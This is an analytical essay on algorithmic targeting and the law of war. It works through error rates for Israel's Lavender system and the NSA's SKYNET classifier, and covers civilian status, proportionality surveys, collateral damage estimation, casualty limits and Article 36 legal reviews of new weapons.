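War can change what patterns of behaviour mean. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, lists clues that a "target machine" might use, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The book does not mention Lavender by name. Changing phones and addresses may be unusual in peacetime, but many civilians do both once bombing has driven families from their homes. One of the officers told +972 Magazine that Palestinians "change phones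 all the time" in war. A test on peacetime data would miss this difference.

### What "10 per cent error" could mean

The meaning of an error rate depends on which group is the denominator. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other adults as fighters.

- Fighters marked: 0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000
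- Non-fighters marked: 0.01 × 970,000 = 9,700
- Total marked: 27,000 + 9,700 = 36,700
- Share of marked people who are not fighters: 9,700 / 36,700 = 26 per cent

The classifier also misses 3,000 fighters, so it makes 12,700 mistakes about a million people. Its makers could truthfully call it 98.7 per cent accurate, although more than a quarter of the people on its list are not fighters. A classifier that marked nobody would be 97 per cent accurate. The list can include so many non-fighters because the base rate is low, as with the drone over the town. Here there is one fighter for every 32 non-fighters.

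A developer who reported "10 per cent error" for this territory might mean any of three things. In all three rows below, the system is assumed to find 27,000 of the fighters.

| Meaning of "10 per cent error" | Non-fighters marked | Share of the list |
|---|---:|---:|
| One marked person in ten is not a fighter | 3,000 | 10% |
| The system misses one fighter in ten, and wrongly marks 1 per cent of non-fighters | 9,700 | 26% |
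| The system wrongly marks one non-fighter in ten | 97,000 | 78% |

The reported check of Lavender best fits the first meaning, because staff sampled people the software had already selected. On that reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly identified as militants. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error from chance alone would be about three percentage points either way, which puts the number misidentified between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The sample could not be used to estimate how many militants Lavender missed.

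The movable threshold creates a bigger uncertainty. Suppose the operators of the invented classifier lower its threshold, so that it finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly marks 3 per cent of everyone else. This adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people to the list, so 93 per cent of the added names are wrong. A sample taken before the change would not have revealed this error rate. If Israeli officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short, the 90 per cent figure may not apply to the people they added.

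The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives a pre-war American and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members of Hamas's military wing. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 marks were right, the list correctly named 33,300 people, more than the whole estimated force. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for some of the difference, and the estimate may have been too low. The sample may also have come from a shorter list, or the checkers may have counted anyone with some affiliation to Hamas as correct, whether or not that person fought.

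The number of people named also matters. In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine, the army approved individual suspects after a long investigation, and the list held only a few dozen senior operatives. On a list of 50 names, a 10 per cent error rate means five people are wrongly listed. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that even software that makes each strike more precise can increase the harm by making many more strikes possible. This argument does not depend on Lavender being inaccurate, so measuring accuracy per target cannot refute it.

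### SKYNET: seven couriers and 55 million phones

The United States had tried something similar in Pakistan. *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked slide presentation dated June 2012, describes an attempt by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The analysts had seven known courier phones and wanted to find which of about 55 million other phones seen in Pakistan behaved similarly. They used 80 features, including travel and calling habits.

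To test the method, the analysts hid one known courier phone at a time, trained the software to separate the rest from ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They used 100,000 randomly chosen phones as the comparison group and assumed that none belonged to a courier. When set to miss half the couriers, their best classifier at first had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, or 180 per 100,000 phones. The rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or eight per 100,000, after they added training examples from phones mentioned in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

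Across 55 million phones, even these low rates produce thousands of false positives. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18 per cent comes to about 99,000. At 0.008 per cent the figure is 4,400. If 100 couriers were using phones in Pakistan, a number invented here for illustration, the better classifier would find 50 of them among some 4,450 marked phones, and about 99 per cent of its marks would be wrong.

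The slides also show how a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. As Nextgov points out, his reporting often took him to conflict areas. The analysts were encouraged that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when a random choice would have produced fewer than one. This is decent evidence that the software could reproduce the agency's suspicions, but it does not establish that they were correct.

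Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*. His objection is sound, because if a test finds three couriers out of seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes Ball calling the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. But he told SC Magazine that the type of algorithm was a good one.

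The claim in Privacy International's title goes well beyond the slides, which describe their results as preliminary and don't mention strikes. SC Magazine called the claim probably untrue. A false-alarm rate like this might be tolerable if an alarm only led an analyst to check a phone record, but appalling if it led to a missile strike.

### Whom an attacker may target

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may deliberately target a person because of their status or conduct. Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel, may be targeted because of their status, even when they are asleep or off duty. Most states hold that the same applies to members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing. Civilians may be targeted because of their conduct, but only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered,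 or who is wounded or captured and no longer fighting.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, published guidance on direct participation in 2009. Saito and Godsoe (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, describe its test as having three criteria, all of which an act must meet:

- The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
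- It must cause that harm directly, normally in one causal step, or form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its purpose must be to support one side in the conflict against the other.

A civilian who fires a rocket meets all three criteria, but someone who sells groceries to the rocket crew does not, even though the crew needs food to fight.

Membership of an armed group is harder to establish, because such groups rarely issue uniforms or publish staff lists. The ICRC counts people as members only if their continuing role is to fight, which it calls a "continuous combat function". On this view, the group's political officials, accountants and cooks remain civilians. Critics find that unfair to regular soldiers, since an enemy may lawfully attack an army cook. Under the United States' wider view, a person can be a member without having a combat role. The Israeli statement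 says that a member of an organised armed group "like the Hamas' military wing" is a lawful target, and so is anyone who directly participates in hostilities. Even on the wider view, working for the Hamas government does not by itself make someone a member of Hamas's military wing.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, though both accept that the duty of distinction binds all states.

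### A label is not a legal status

A classifier learns whatever category its training labels describe. One person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, and that the term "Hamas operative" was loose enough to cover civil defence workers. Civil defence workers fight fires and rescue people from rubble, and working for a Hamas-run ministry does not make them fighters. Police officers are also ordinarily civilians unless they belong to a fighting force or take a direct part in hostilities.

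Suppose 50,000 people fit the label "affiliated with Hamas", of whom 30,000 are fighters and 20,000 are police officers, clerks and rescue workers who do not fight. A perfect classifier would mark exactly those 50,000 people, and 40 per cent of them would be civilians. More data or a better algorithm would not lower that share, because the classifier already applies the label correctly.

Loose labels can also spread the error to people outside the category. If the software learns from rescue workers, it may treat their pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and then mark civilians who have similar patterns but no tie to Hamas. An officer who used Lavender said that when the army broadened its definition of an operative, the software began to mark police and civil defence personnel. He drew a distinction close to the one in law: "They help the Hamas government, but they don't really endanger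 soldiers."

Whether a person is a lawful target can also change over time. Someone who left Hamas's military wing years ago may still have the contacts and travel history of a member, but has regained civilian protection. A civilian who once carried ammunition may have been a lawful target that afternoon but not the following week. A label taken from an old intelligence file does not reflect these changes unless someone updates it.

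Finally, Lavender's data often describe a phone rather than its current user, so an attack based on them can kill the wrong person. The officers said the software sometimes marked people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant, or who shared a militant's name and nickname. Even if the phone's former owner was correctly identified as a militant, that gives no legal ground for attacking a son who now uses it.

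A test of lawful targeting would therefore have to check the sample against the legal category. Reviewers would ask whether each marked person belonged to a fighting force at the time, or what hostile act he was carrying out, and whether the phone was his. The reported check of Lavender measured "affiliation with Hamas", which an analyst can assess without answering any of these questions.

### How sure an attacker must be

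No treaty sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. If any doubt ruled out an attack, armies could hardly fight, so lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have believed given the available information. Under Britain's military manual, the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed that information. The Pentagon's law of war manual once stated that customary law contained no such presumption, but under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court, in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required thorough verification of a suspect's identity and activities and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army.

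Defenders of statistical targeting can point out that soldiers often act on worse evidence. A sentry who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may have seconds to decide and may be right less than nine times in ten. One Lavender user said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and fear do cause soldiers to kill civilians.

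But the sentry has no time to learn more, while an officer who plans to bomb a sleeping man's house usually does. Under the duty to take feasible precautions, the same 90 per cent chance could be enough at the checkpoint and too little for a planned strike, if another hour of work would have resolved the doubt. Another user of the system defended its margin of error by saying that junior militants were not worth an officer's time. That argument about priorities is hard to reconcile with a duty to verify each target.

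Some lawyers would let the required certainty vary with the stakes, much as the cost-weighted threshold does for a Patriot crew. Others insist on a minimum certainty that military advantage cannot lower. Under either approach, a list's average accuracy is a poor guide to an individual case. In the invented territory, 74 per cent of the people marked are fighters, but the proportion is likely to be much lower among those who barely pass the threshold.

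### What a brief check adds

A human check reduces errors only if it adds evidence that the software lacked or misread. Listening for a man's voice adds such evidence. If half of the 9,700 wrongly marked people in the invented territory were women, which is a generous assumption, the check would remove 4,850 of them, and the share of non-fighters on the list would fall from 26 to 15 per cent. The check would not remove wrongly marked men, such as a man whose militant brother had given him his phone.

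A second kind of analyst would examine independent evidence and catch 80 per cent of the wrong marks, but mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the fighters. The list would then hold 25,650 fighters and 1,940 others, so the share of non-fighters would drop to 7 per cent. The Israeli directives describe this second kind of check, and the officers describe the first. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, reports that the army rejects "outright" the charge of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. A legal requirement for a signature cannot establish which check took place, but records of how long analysts spent, what they looked at and how many names they rejected would settle much of the question.

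Longer checks would have been possible but labor-intensive. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. The greater obstacle may have been a lack of evidence. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. For many names, an analyst with half an hour might have found little beyond the data that had produced the score. Article 50 would have required the army to treat a man as a civilian if that left real doubt about whether he was a fighter.

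## An experiment on proportionality judgements

An army that has correctly identified a fighter may still have no right to bomb him. If he is at home, proportionality requires the commander to ask whether killing him would justify the deaths of his neighbours. In 2020 researchers reported that military officers and academic experts given the same facts disagreed about how many civilian deaths were too many.

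### What the rule requires

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan and approve attacks to apply the same test, and to call an attack off if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude from state practice that the rule is also customary law, so it binds states outside the Protocol, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

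Expected harm means the deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker foresees as a side effect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* explains that harm is weighed against advantage only when it is incidental to an attack on a military objective. Anticipated advantage is the military gain the attacker hopes for, and the words "concrete and direct" exclude remote gains, such as lower morale among the enemy public. Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as part of the gain.

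The treaty does not define "excessive". Wright, preparing to deploy to Iraq in 2007, asked a panel at a US Army law course whether there was any consensus on what the word meant. The panellists were an Israeli military lawyer, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

Lawyers usually fill the gap by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal adopted this standard. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way, and it expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. The International Criminal Court's statute sets a higher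 bar for conviction, requiring that the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive".

Proportionality depends on what the commander knew, or should have found out, before the attack. If a bus turns unexpectedly into the street as a bomb falls and eleven passengers die, the decision to attack may still have been lawful. If a commander expects thirty civilian deaths from an attack to kill one sentry, the decision is almost certainly unlawful, even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody is hurt. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by JINSA, a pro-Israel American think tank, argues that critics "must ultimately focus on the attack decision, and not the attack outcome". It accepts that outcomes are part of the evidence. Repeated outcomes are stronger evidence, because a commander whose strikes regularly kill three times as many people as he expected can't keep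 claiming that his expectations are reasonable.

A casualty ratio for a whole war is an even worse measure, because the law applies to each attack separately. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that an Israeli military spokesman called a ratio of two dead civilians per Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". If every strike killed one fighter, the ratio would be the same whether each strike also killed two civilians, or half killed no civilians and the other half killed four.

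Incidental harm that meets the proportionality test is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it, as an ICRC expert meeting report points out.

### One strike, two answers

A hypothetical strike shows how much a proportionality judgement depends on the word "excessive". An armed group makes rockets in the basement of an apartment building. The army expects that bombing the workshop tonight would kill six civilians and prevent the group from firing 80 rockets in the time it would need to set up another workshop. Two officers accept both figures and agree that no smaller weapon would work.

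The first officer would accept one civilian death for every 20 rockets prevented. About one rocket in 20 kills somebody, so he would accept one death to prevent about one other. His limit for preventing 80 rockets is 80 / 20 = 4 deaths, and he rejects the strike.

The second officer would accept one death for every 10 rockets prevented. She points out that the rockets have also closed the port through which the army gets its fuel, so preventing them has military value beyond the lives saved. Her limit is 80 / 10 = 8 deaths, and she approves the strike.

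The harm is excessive if D > k × R, where D is the expected civilian deaths, R is the rockets prevented and k is the deaths an officer would accept per rocket. Here D is 6 and R is 80, so the two sides are equal when k is 0.075. The first officer's k is 0.05 and the second's is 0.1, so only the first would judge the harm excessive. Better intelligence would improve the estimates of D and R, but it would not settle what k should be.

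The officers disagree only when the expected toll is between four and eight deaths. Both would refuse a strike expected to kill thirty. If most residents were out at noon and the expected toll fell to two, both would approve a strike then, and the duty to take precautions would require them to wait until noon if waiting had no drawbacks. Few commanders would use such a formula, but anyone who approves some strikes and refuses others is applying some exchange rate, just as a Patriot's firing threshold implies a ratio between the two kinds of error.

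### What the researchers did and found

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The researchers gave them two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

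The researchers judged the answers by three criteria. Convergence meant that experts gave similar answers. Sensitivity meant that the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, such as the target's value. Robustness meant that the answers resisted bias.

The academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the principle in the abstract, while the lay participants did not. But neither the academics nor the officers reached what the researchers considered reasonable convergence. In terms of the rocket workshop, the experts knew that D and R both mattered and in which direction, but they did not agree on k.

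Responses also differed by nationality, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Among both academics and officers, Americans and non-Americans differed considerably in how much they agreed among themselves. Statman, a philosopher who helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, told the Institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their "international counterparts". His claim goes further than the study, which compared Israeli officers only with Americans.

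De Wijze and colleagues concluded that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when both sides try to obey it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, another of the researchers, said the rule lacks a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. Amichai Cohen, who directs the Institute's national security programme, concluded that armies should therefore concentrate on how they reach a decision and how they investigate the harm afterwards. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers doubted that experts could offer practical guidance at all and turned to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides.

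### Objections to surveys of this kind

The main objections come from an earlier dispute about a different survey. Three scholars of military law, Blank, Corn and Jensen, criticised Janina Dill's survey on collateral damage for using scenarios that lacked context, asking people to judge the results of attacks, and seeking the views of lay people. Dill replied in *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, published in Just Security.

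Dill defended the scenarios' limited context by arguing that someone still has to weigh lives against military gain after considering every detail, and that a richer scenario would partly measure how people interpreted the details. This is a good reason to use short scenarios to isolate k, but a weaker reason to use them to forecast what armies do, because real officers also have rules of engagement, a legal adviser and a memory of what superiors recently approved, all of which may make their decisions more alike. Individuals who answer alone may therefore disagree more than military staffs would.

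Dill defended asking about results because civilians experience war through its results, and she was not asking them to judge the commander. A survey about the legal rule, however, must ask about expected harm. She also defended surveying lay people, arguing that weighing lives against military gain is a moral judgement that needs no technical military skill. The objection to surveying lay people barely affects the main finding of De Wijze and colleagues, because the disagreement they found was among officers and academics.

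Answers to hypothetical scenarios may also be poor predictors of wartime conduct. The Israeli officers in the study were the more restrained group, but three years after the study was published, their army authorised strikes that it expected to kill many more civilians than its earlier rules had usually allowed.

Related research has found further sources of disagreement. Danielson (2024) studied lay people's reactions to bombings that endanger unidentified bystanders, and found that people often assumed the bystanders were guilty. British participants endorsed bombing less than Americans did. The assumption of guilt affects the count of expected civilian deaths before any weighing begins, because an officer who takes a bystander for a fighter does not count that person. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) examines how attackers should weigh the lives of children. Two officers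 who expect the same six deaths, including four children under ten, could disagree because they weigh the children's lives differently.

### Testing without an answer key

Researchers who test language models on close proportionality cases have no agreed answer to score them against. Someone testing image recognition can usually write an answer key, because a photograph either shows a tank or does not. Averaging expert opinions on a proportionality case does not produce an agreed answer. If half a panel would accept two deaths and the other half 20, the average is 11, which nobody proposed.

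Testers can still check consistency. Sensitivity and robustness, two of the three criteria in the experiment, apply to software as well as people, and neither requires a correct number. If a tester raises the expected deaths and changes nothing else, a refusal should never turn into an approval. The same facts in a different order should produce the same recommendation.

Whether the civilians' nationality should matter is more contentious. The philosophers Walzer and Margalit imagined the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah seizing Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and varied which civilians were at risk. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) criticises their proposal that Israel should accept no more collateral damage among foreigners than it would among its own captured citizens. A tester could swap the nationalities in a scenario and see whether the system's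 recommendation changed. People who think a state owes more to its own citizens would say that it should change, so even this check depends on how the tester answers a moral question.

Software could pass every one of these consistency checks and still accept a thousand civilian deaths to kill any sentry. Testers can add cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the sentry, and reject a system that gets them wrong. Passing these cases shows only that a system avoids extreme errors. It does not test the close cases, which commanders would most want help with.

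Supporters of automation could cite the experiment in support. If experts disagree this much, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty. Software could apply one declared weighting to every strike, which would make decisions more uniform and easier to audit. But somebody would still have to choose the weighting, and a bad choice would affect every strike in the war. The experiment gives no reason to trust that person's weighting more than anyone else's. It also doesn't show that a human commander will judge well, though a commander can at least give reasons for a decision and stand trial for it.

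### Estimating deaths before a strike

Casualty estimates are much easier to test than the final judgement because they concern facts. The American armed forces call the process of producing them collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out an early version of the method, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) shows that the services still teach a standard method.

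The method has five levels. At the first four, planners check for civilian buildings and people within the area the weapon could affect, which shrinks as they refine the choice of weapon and how it is delivered. Slides by Van Hoofstat (2018) show the radius falling from 500 metres at the first level to 20 metres at the fourth. If civilians remain at risk, planners go to the fifth level and estimate the casualties. In Van Hoofstat's example, a headquarters in Tripoli, the estimate for the same bomb is 250 by day and 12 by night, and the instruction is "Night time attack only".

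In Gaza the Israeli army often used a cruder method. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how the army divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If use suggested that half the residents had left a sector, officers assumed that half had left each building in it. A building with ten pre-war residents would count as holding five.

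The method has several weaknesses. Phones drop off the network when the power fails, small children don't carry them, and displaced families crowd together. Suppose a sector has 20 buildings that each housed ten people, and half of the 200 residents have left. If the remaining 100 have gathered in five buildings, those five hold 20 people each and the other 15 are empty, but the method assigns every building the average of five. Officers who wait until a militant is at home with his relatives will also tend to choose occupied buildings, so the average can be too low for the buildings they bomb.

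Estimates also go out of date. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a strike aimed at a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. The investigation is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

Counting the dead can test the estimates, though it cannot settle whether a single strike was proportionate. A strike estimated to kill five people may kill 15 through bad luck, but if a hundred strikes with that estimate kill 1,500, the estimates are far too low. According to Kingsley's sources, the Israeli army rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike, so officers could hardly assess the model. American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about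 its accuracy in November 2023. The Israeli military's statement to the newspaper did not address questions about the model.

The Just Security article accepts some uses of statistics. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 tanks a month, while intelligence reports had put it at 1,400. The mathematicians' success became clear only because someone later compared their estimate with German records, which showed 245. In Gaza, drones could have checked many buildings before a strike, and reviewers could have corrected the formula afterwards. The article argues that an army that omits feasible checks of this kind breaches its duty to take precautions. The Israeli army could reply that better intelligence was sometimes unavailable early in the war. That may be true of some strikes, but it would not excuse a general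 practice of omitting checks.

Estimates can also be too high, which leads commanders to give up lawful strikes needlessly. Defense Daily quotes an argument for checking whether American estimates are too high as well as too low. Chapa argues that armed forces are obliged to reduce the uncertainty that AI-enabled systems introduce, by improving the software and by training commanders to recognise its failures. Both proposals would improve D and leave k to the commander.

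### Casualty limits

Many armed forces use the estimate to determine who may approve a strike. Michel Paradis, a human rights lawyer, explains that American planners might accept one or two civilian deaths to kill an al-Qaeda member who was plotting an attack, and more to kill Osama bin Laden (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). The numbers are secret, and strikes with higher estimates go further up the chain of command for approval. Until 2018, American doctrine included a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander needed a superior's approval.

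Israeli protocols have four levels of risk, which permit no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. According to Kingsley, officers in earlier Gaza wars approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, and could sometimes risk five deaths but rarely ten or more. On 7 October 2023 the military leadership made 20 the standard and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes at that level, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters at home, the kind of target that Lavender listed. Senior generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally allowed a strike on a Hamas leader that endangered over 100 civilians.

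An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, enough for 25 strikes at the new per-strike limit. The army removed the daily cap two days later. In November it halved the per-strike limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

The Israeli military told the New York Times that its rules had changed but that its methods "adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict "unprecedented" and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels, and fighters who hid among civilians. A senior officer said the leadership had believed that Israel faced an existential threat. That belief does little to justify a higher toll for each target, though it may explain why the army wanted to hit more of them. The law weighs deaths against the advantage anticipated from the attack, and the greater importance of the whole war does not make killing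 one junior fighter much more advantageous.

The best argument for numerical limits is that they make people confront the question. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation". A limit can also restrain an angry or frightened officer, and investigators can check afterwards whether anyone exceeded it, which is much harder to do with a vaguer instruction to avoid excessive harm.

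The objection is that a number can replace the weighing the law requires. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians to destroy a small ammunition store would fall within a limit of 20 and could still be excessive. A strike expected to kill 21 might be lawful if it stopped a missile attack on a city. The Israeli rules still required officers to compare the risk with the target's value. But when the same limit covers a rocket factory and a lookout, a hurried officer may treat it as permission. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might even read the daily figure of 500 as a quota. Military officials described that order as a precaution to cap the number of strikes.

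The objection is weaker against a limit that only triggers a second opinion. An officer who expects a strike to kill 12 people must have a superior weigh the case again if the limit is five, but not if it is 20. Raising the limit in Gaza therefore removed a layer of review from the strikes that most needed one, just as the estimates behind them were becoming less reliable. A low limit that rises with the target's value would keep more of this weighing, though it would slow an army down.

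Even a well-chosen limit gives an officer no reason to look for a less harmful option once the estimated harm falls below it. In 2014 the Israeli military phoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before bombing it. Nobody died, and al-Najjar escaped. In October 2023 the military bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings without giving any warning. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his family.

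## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of a new weapon while they are still designing it or deciding whether to buy it, long before a commander has to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality to an attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The state may not field a weapon if every use would be unlawful, but it may field one with restrictions if only some uses would be.

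The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) traces the idea of reviewing new weapons to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive projectiles and agreed to reach an understanding about future improvements in weapons. Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol made them a treaty duty.

### The order of a review

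Article 36 prescribes no method, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out steps he considers self-evident. Reviewers first ask whether the duty applies. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

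According to the ICRC guide, even a 40-year-old rifle is "new" to a state that is buying it for the first time. An existing weapon needs another review if engineers alter its function, or if the state joins a treaty that may affect its legality.

Reviewers then check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon. Treaties prohibit biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, and many states have also given up anti-personnel landmines. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so reviewers must assess them under the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective.

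Some lawyers would also review new weapons against the Martens Clause, a passage in the Protocol that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers their case. If the clause were a rule in its own right, it could prohibit machines that choose which people to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

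If no rule bans the weapon outright, reviewers work out what conditions to attach to its use. Buchan's example is an autonomous weapon that sets things on fire. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, so he would allow such a weapon only against structures or vehicles with nobody inside. Testers then have to find out how reliably the software can tell an empty truck from an occupied one.

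Reviewers need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use. A soldier could murder a prisoner with any rifle, so a review that considered every possible crime would reject every weapon. Article 36 also does not require reviewers to assess whether the weapon is effective, ethical or worth its price.

### Who reviews, and when

A standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander may carry out the review. Reviewers must know the relevant law, which can include human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war, and understand the weapon well enough to interpret its test results. Buchan doubts that commanders could meet these requirements for complex AI, since they may be unable to consult the engineers who built it.

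The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it. An early review can be brief, but reviewers usually look more closely once development starts. If the weapon passes at that stage, the final check before it enters service can be shorter. A state that buys a finished weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another government's approval. Buchan quotes a warning by McClelland, a British military lawyer, that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". A buyer may also plan to use the weapon in ways the maker never considered.

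### National practice

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but in 2019 fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Buchan takes that figure from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. The count presumably includes the United States and Israel, which have not joined, so at most about one party in ten had a known procedure. Many of the other parties make few weapons of their own, but the duty also applies to weapons they buy.

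The number of states that review new weapons has probably grown. In 2006 the ICRC had copies of six states' rules for reviewing weapons. France and the United Kingdom said that they also reviewed weapons, but they had not released their instructions. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva at which government experts described their national practice.

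| State | Basis for its reviews | Notable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Treaty duty | Published a guide in 2024 that extends review across an autonomous weapon's life |
| United Kingdom | Treaty duty | Reviews equipment that another state has already reviewed, and considers how the law may develop |
| United States | Department of Defense policy | Reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods in general |
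| Israel | Its own choice | Calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | Treaty duty | Count a targeting sensor as part of a missile system if it is a critical component |

Customary law binds states without a treaty, but the United States has told other governments that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel endorses reviews but has not called them a customary duty. Some lawyers therefore look to the Geneva Conventions, which require states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. Buchan agrees that a state can hardly do this without checking its weapons. But he considers the resulting duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies only before a weapon enters service and covers only the law of war.

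Most reviews are secret. States have good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from their enemies, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a review was rigorous, or whether it happened at all. Governments have been more willing to describe their procedures than to release their findings. France has proposed that states exchange information on procedures and agree on best practice. This would help a country setting up its first review, although a good procedure does not prove that reviewers ever reject or restrict a weapon.

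### An armed vehicle and its conditions of use

Traditional reviews mostly leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, since compliance depends on the circumstances of each attack. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force argues in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that this approach fails when software selects the targets. Reviewers then have to establish whether the software can do so lawfully. He proposes adding a "functional review", in which testers run the system through realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations.

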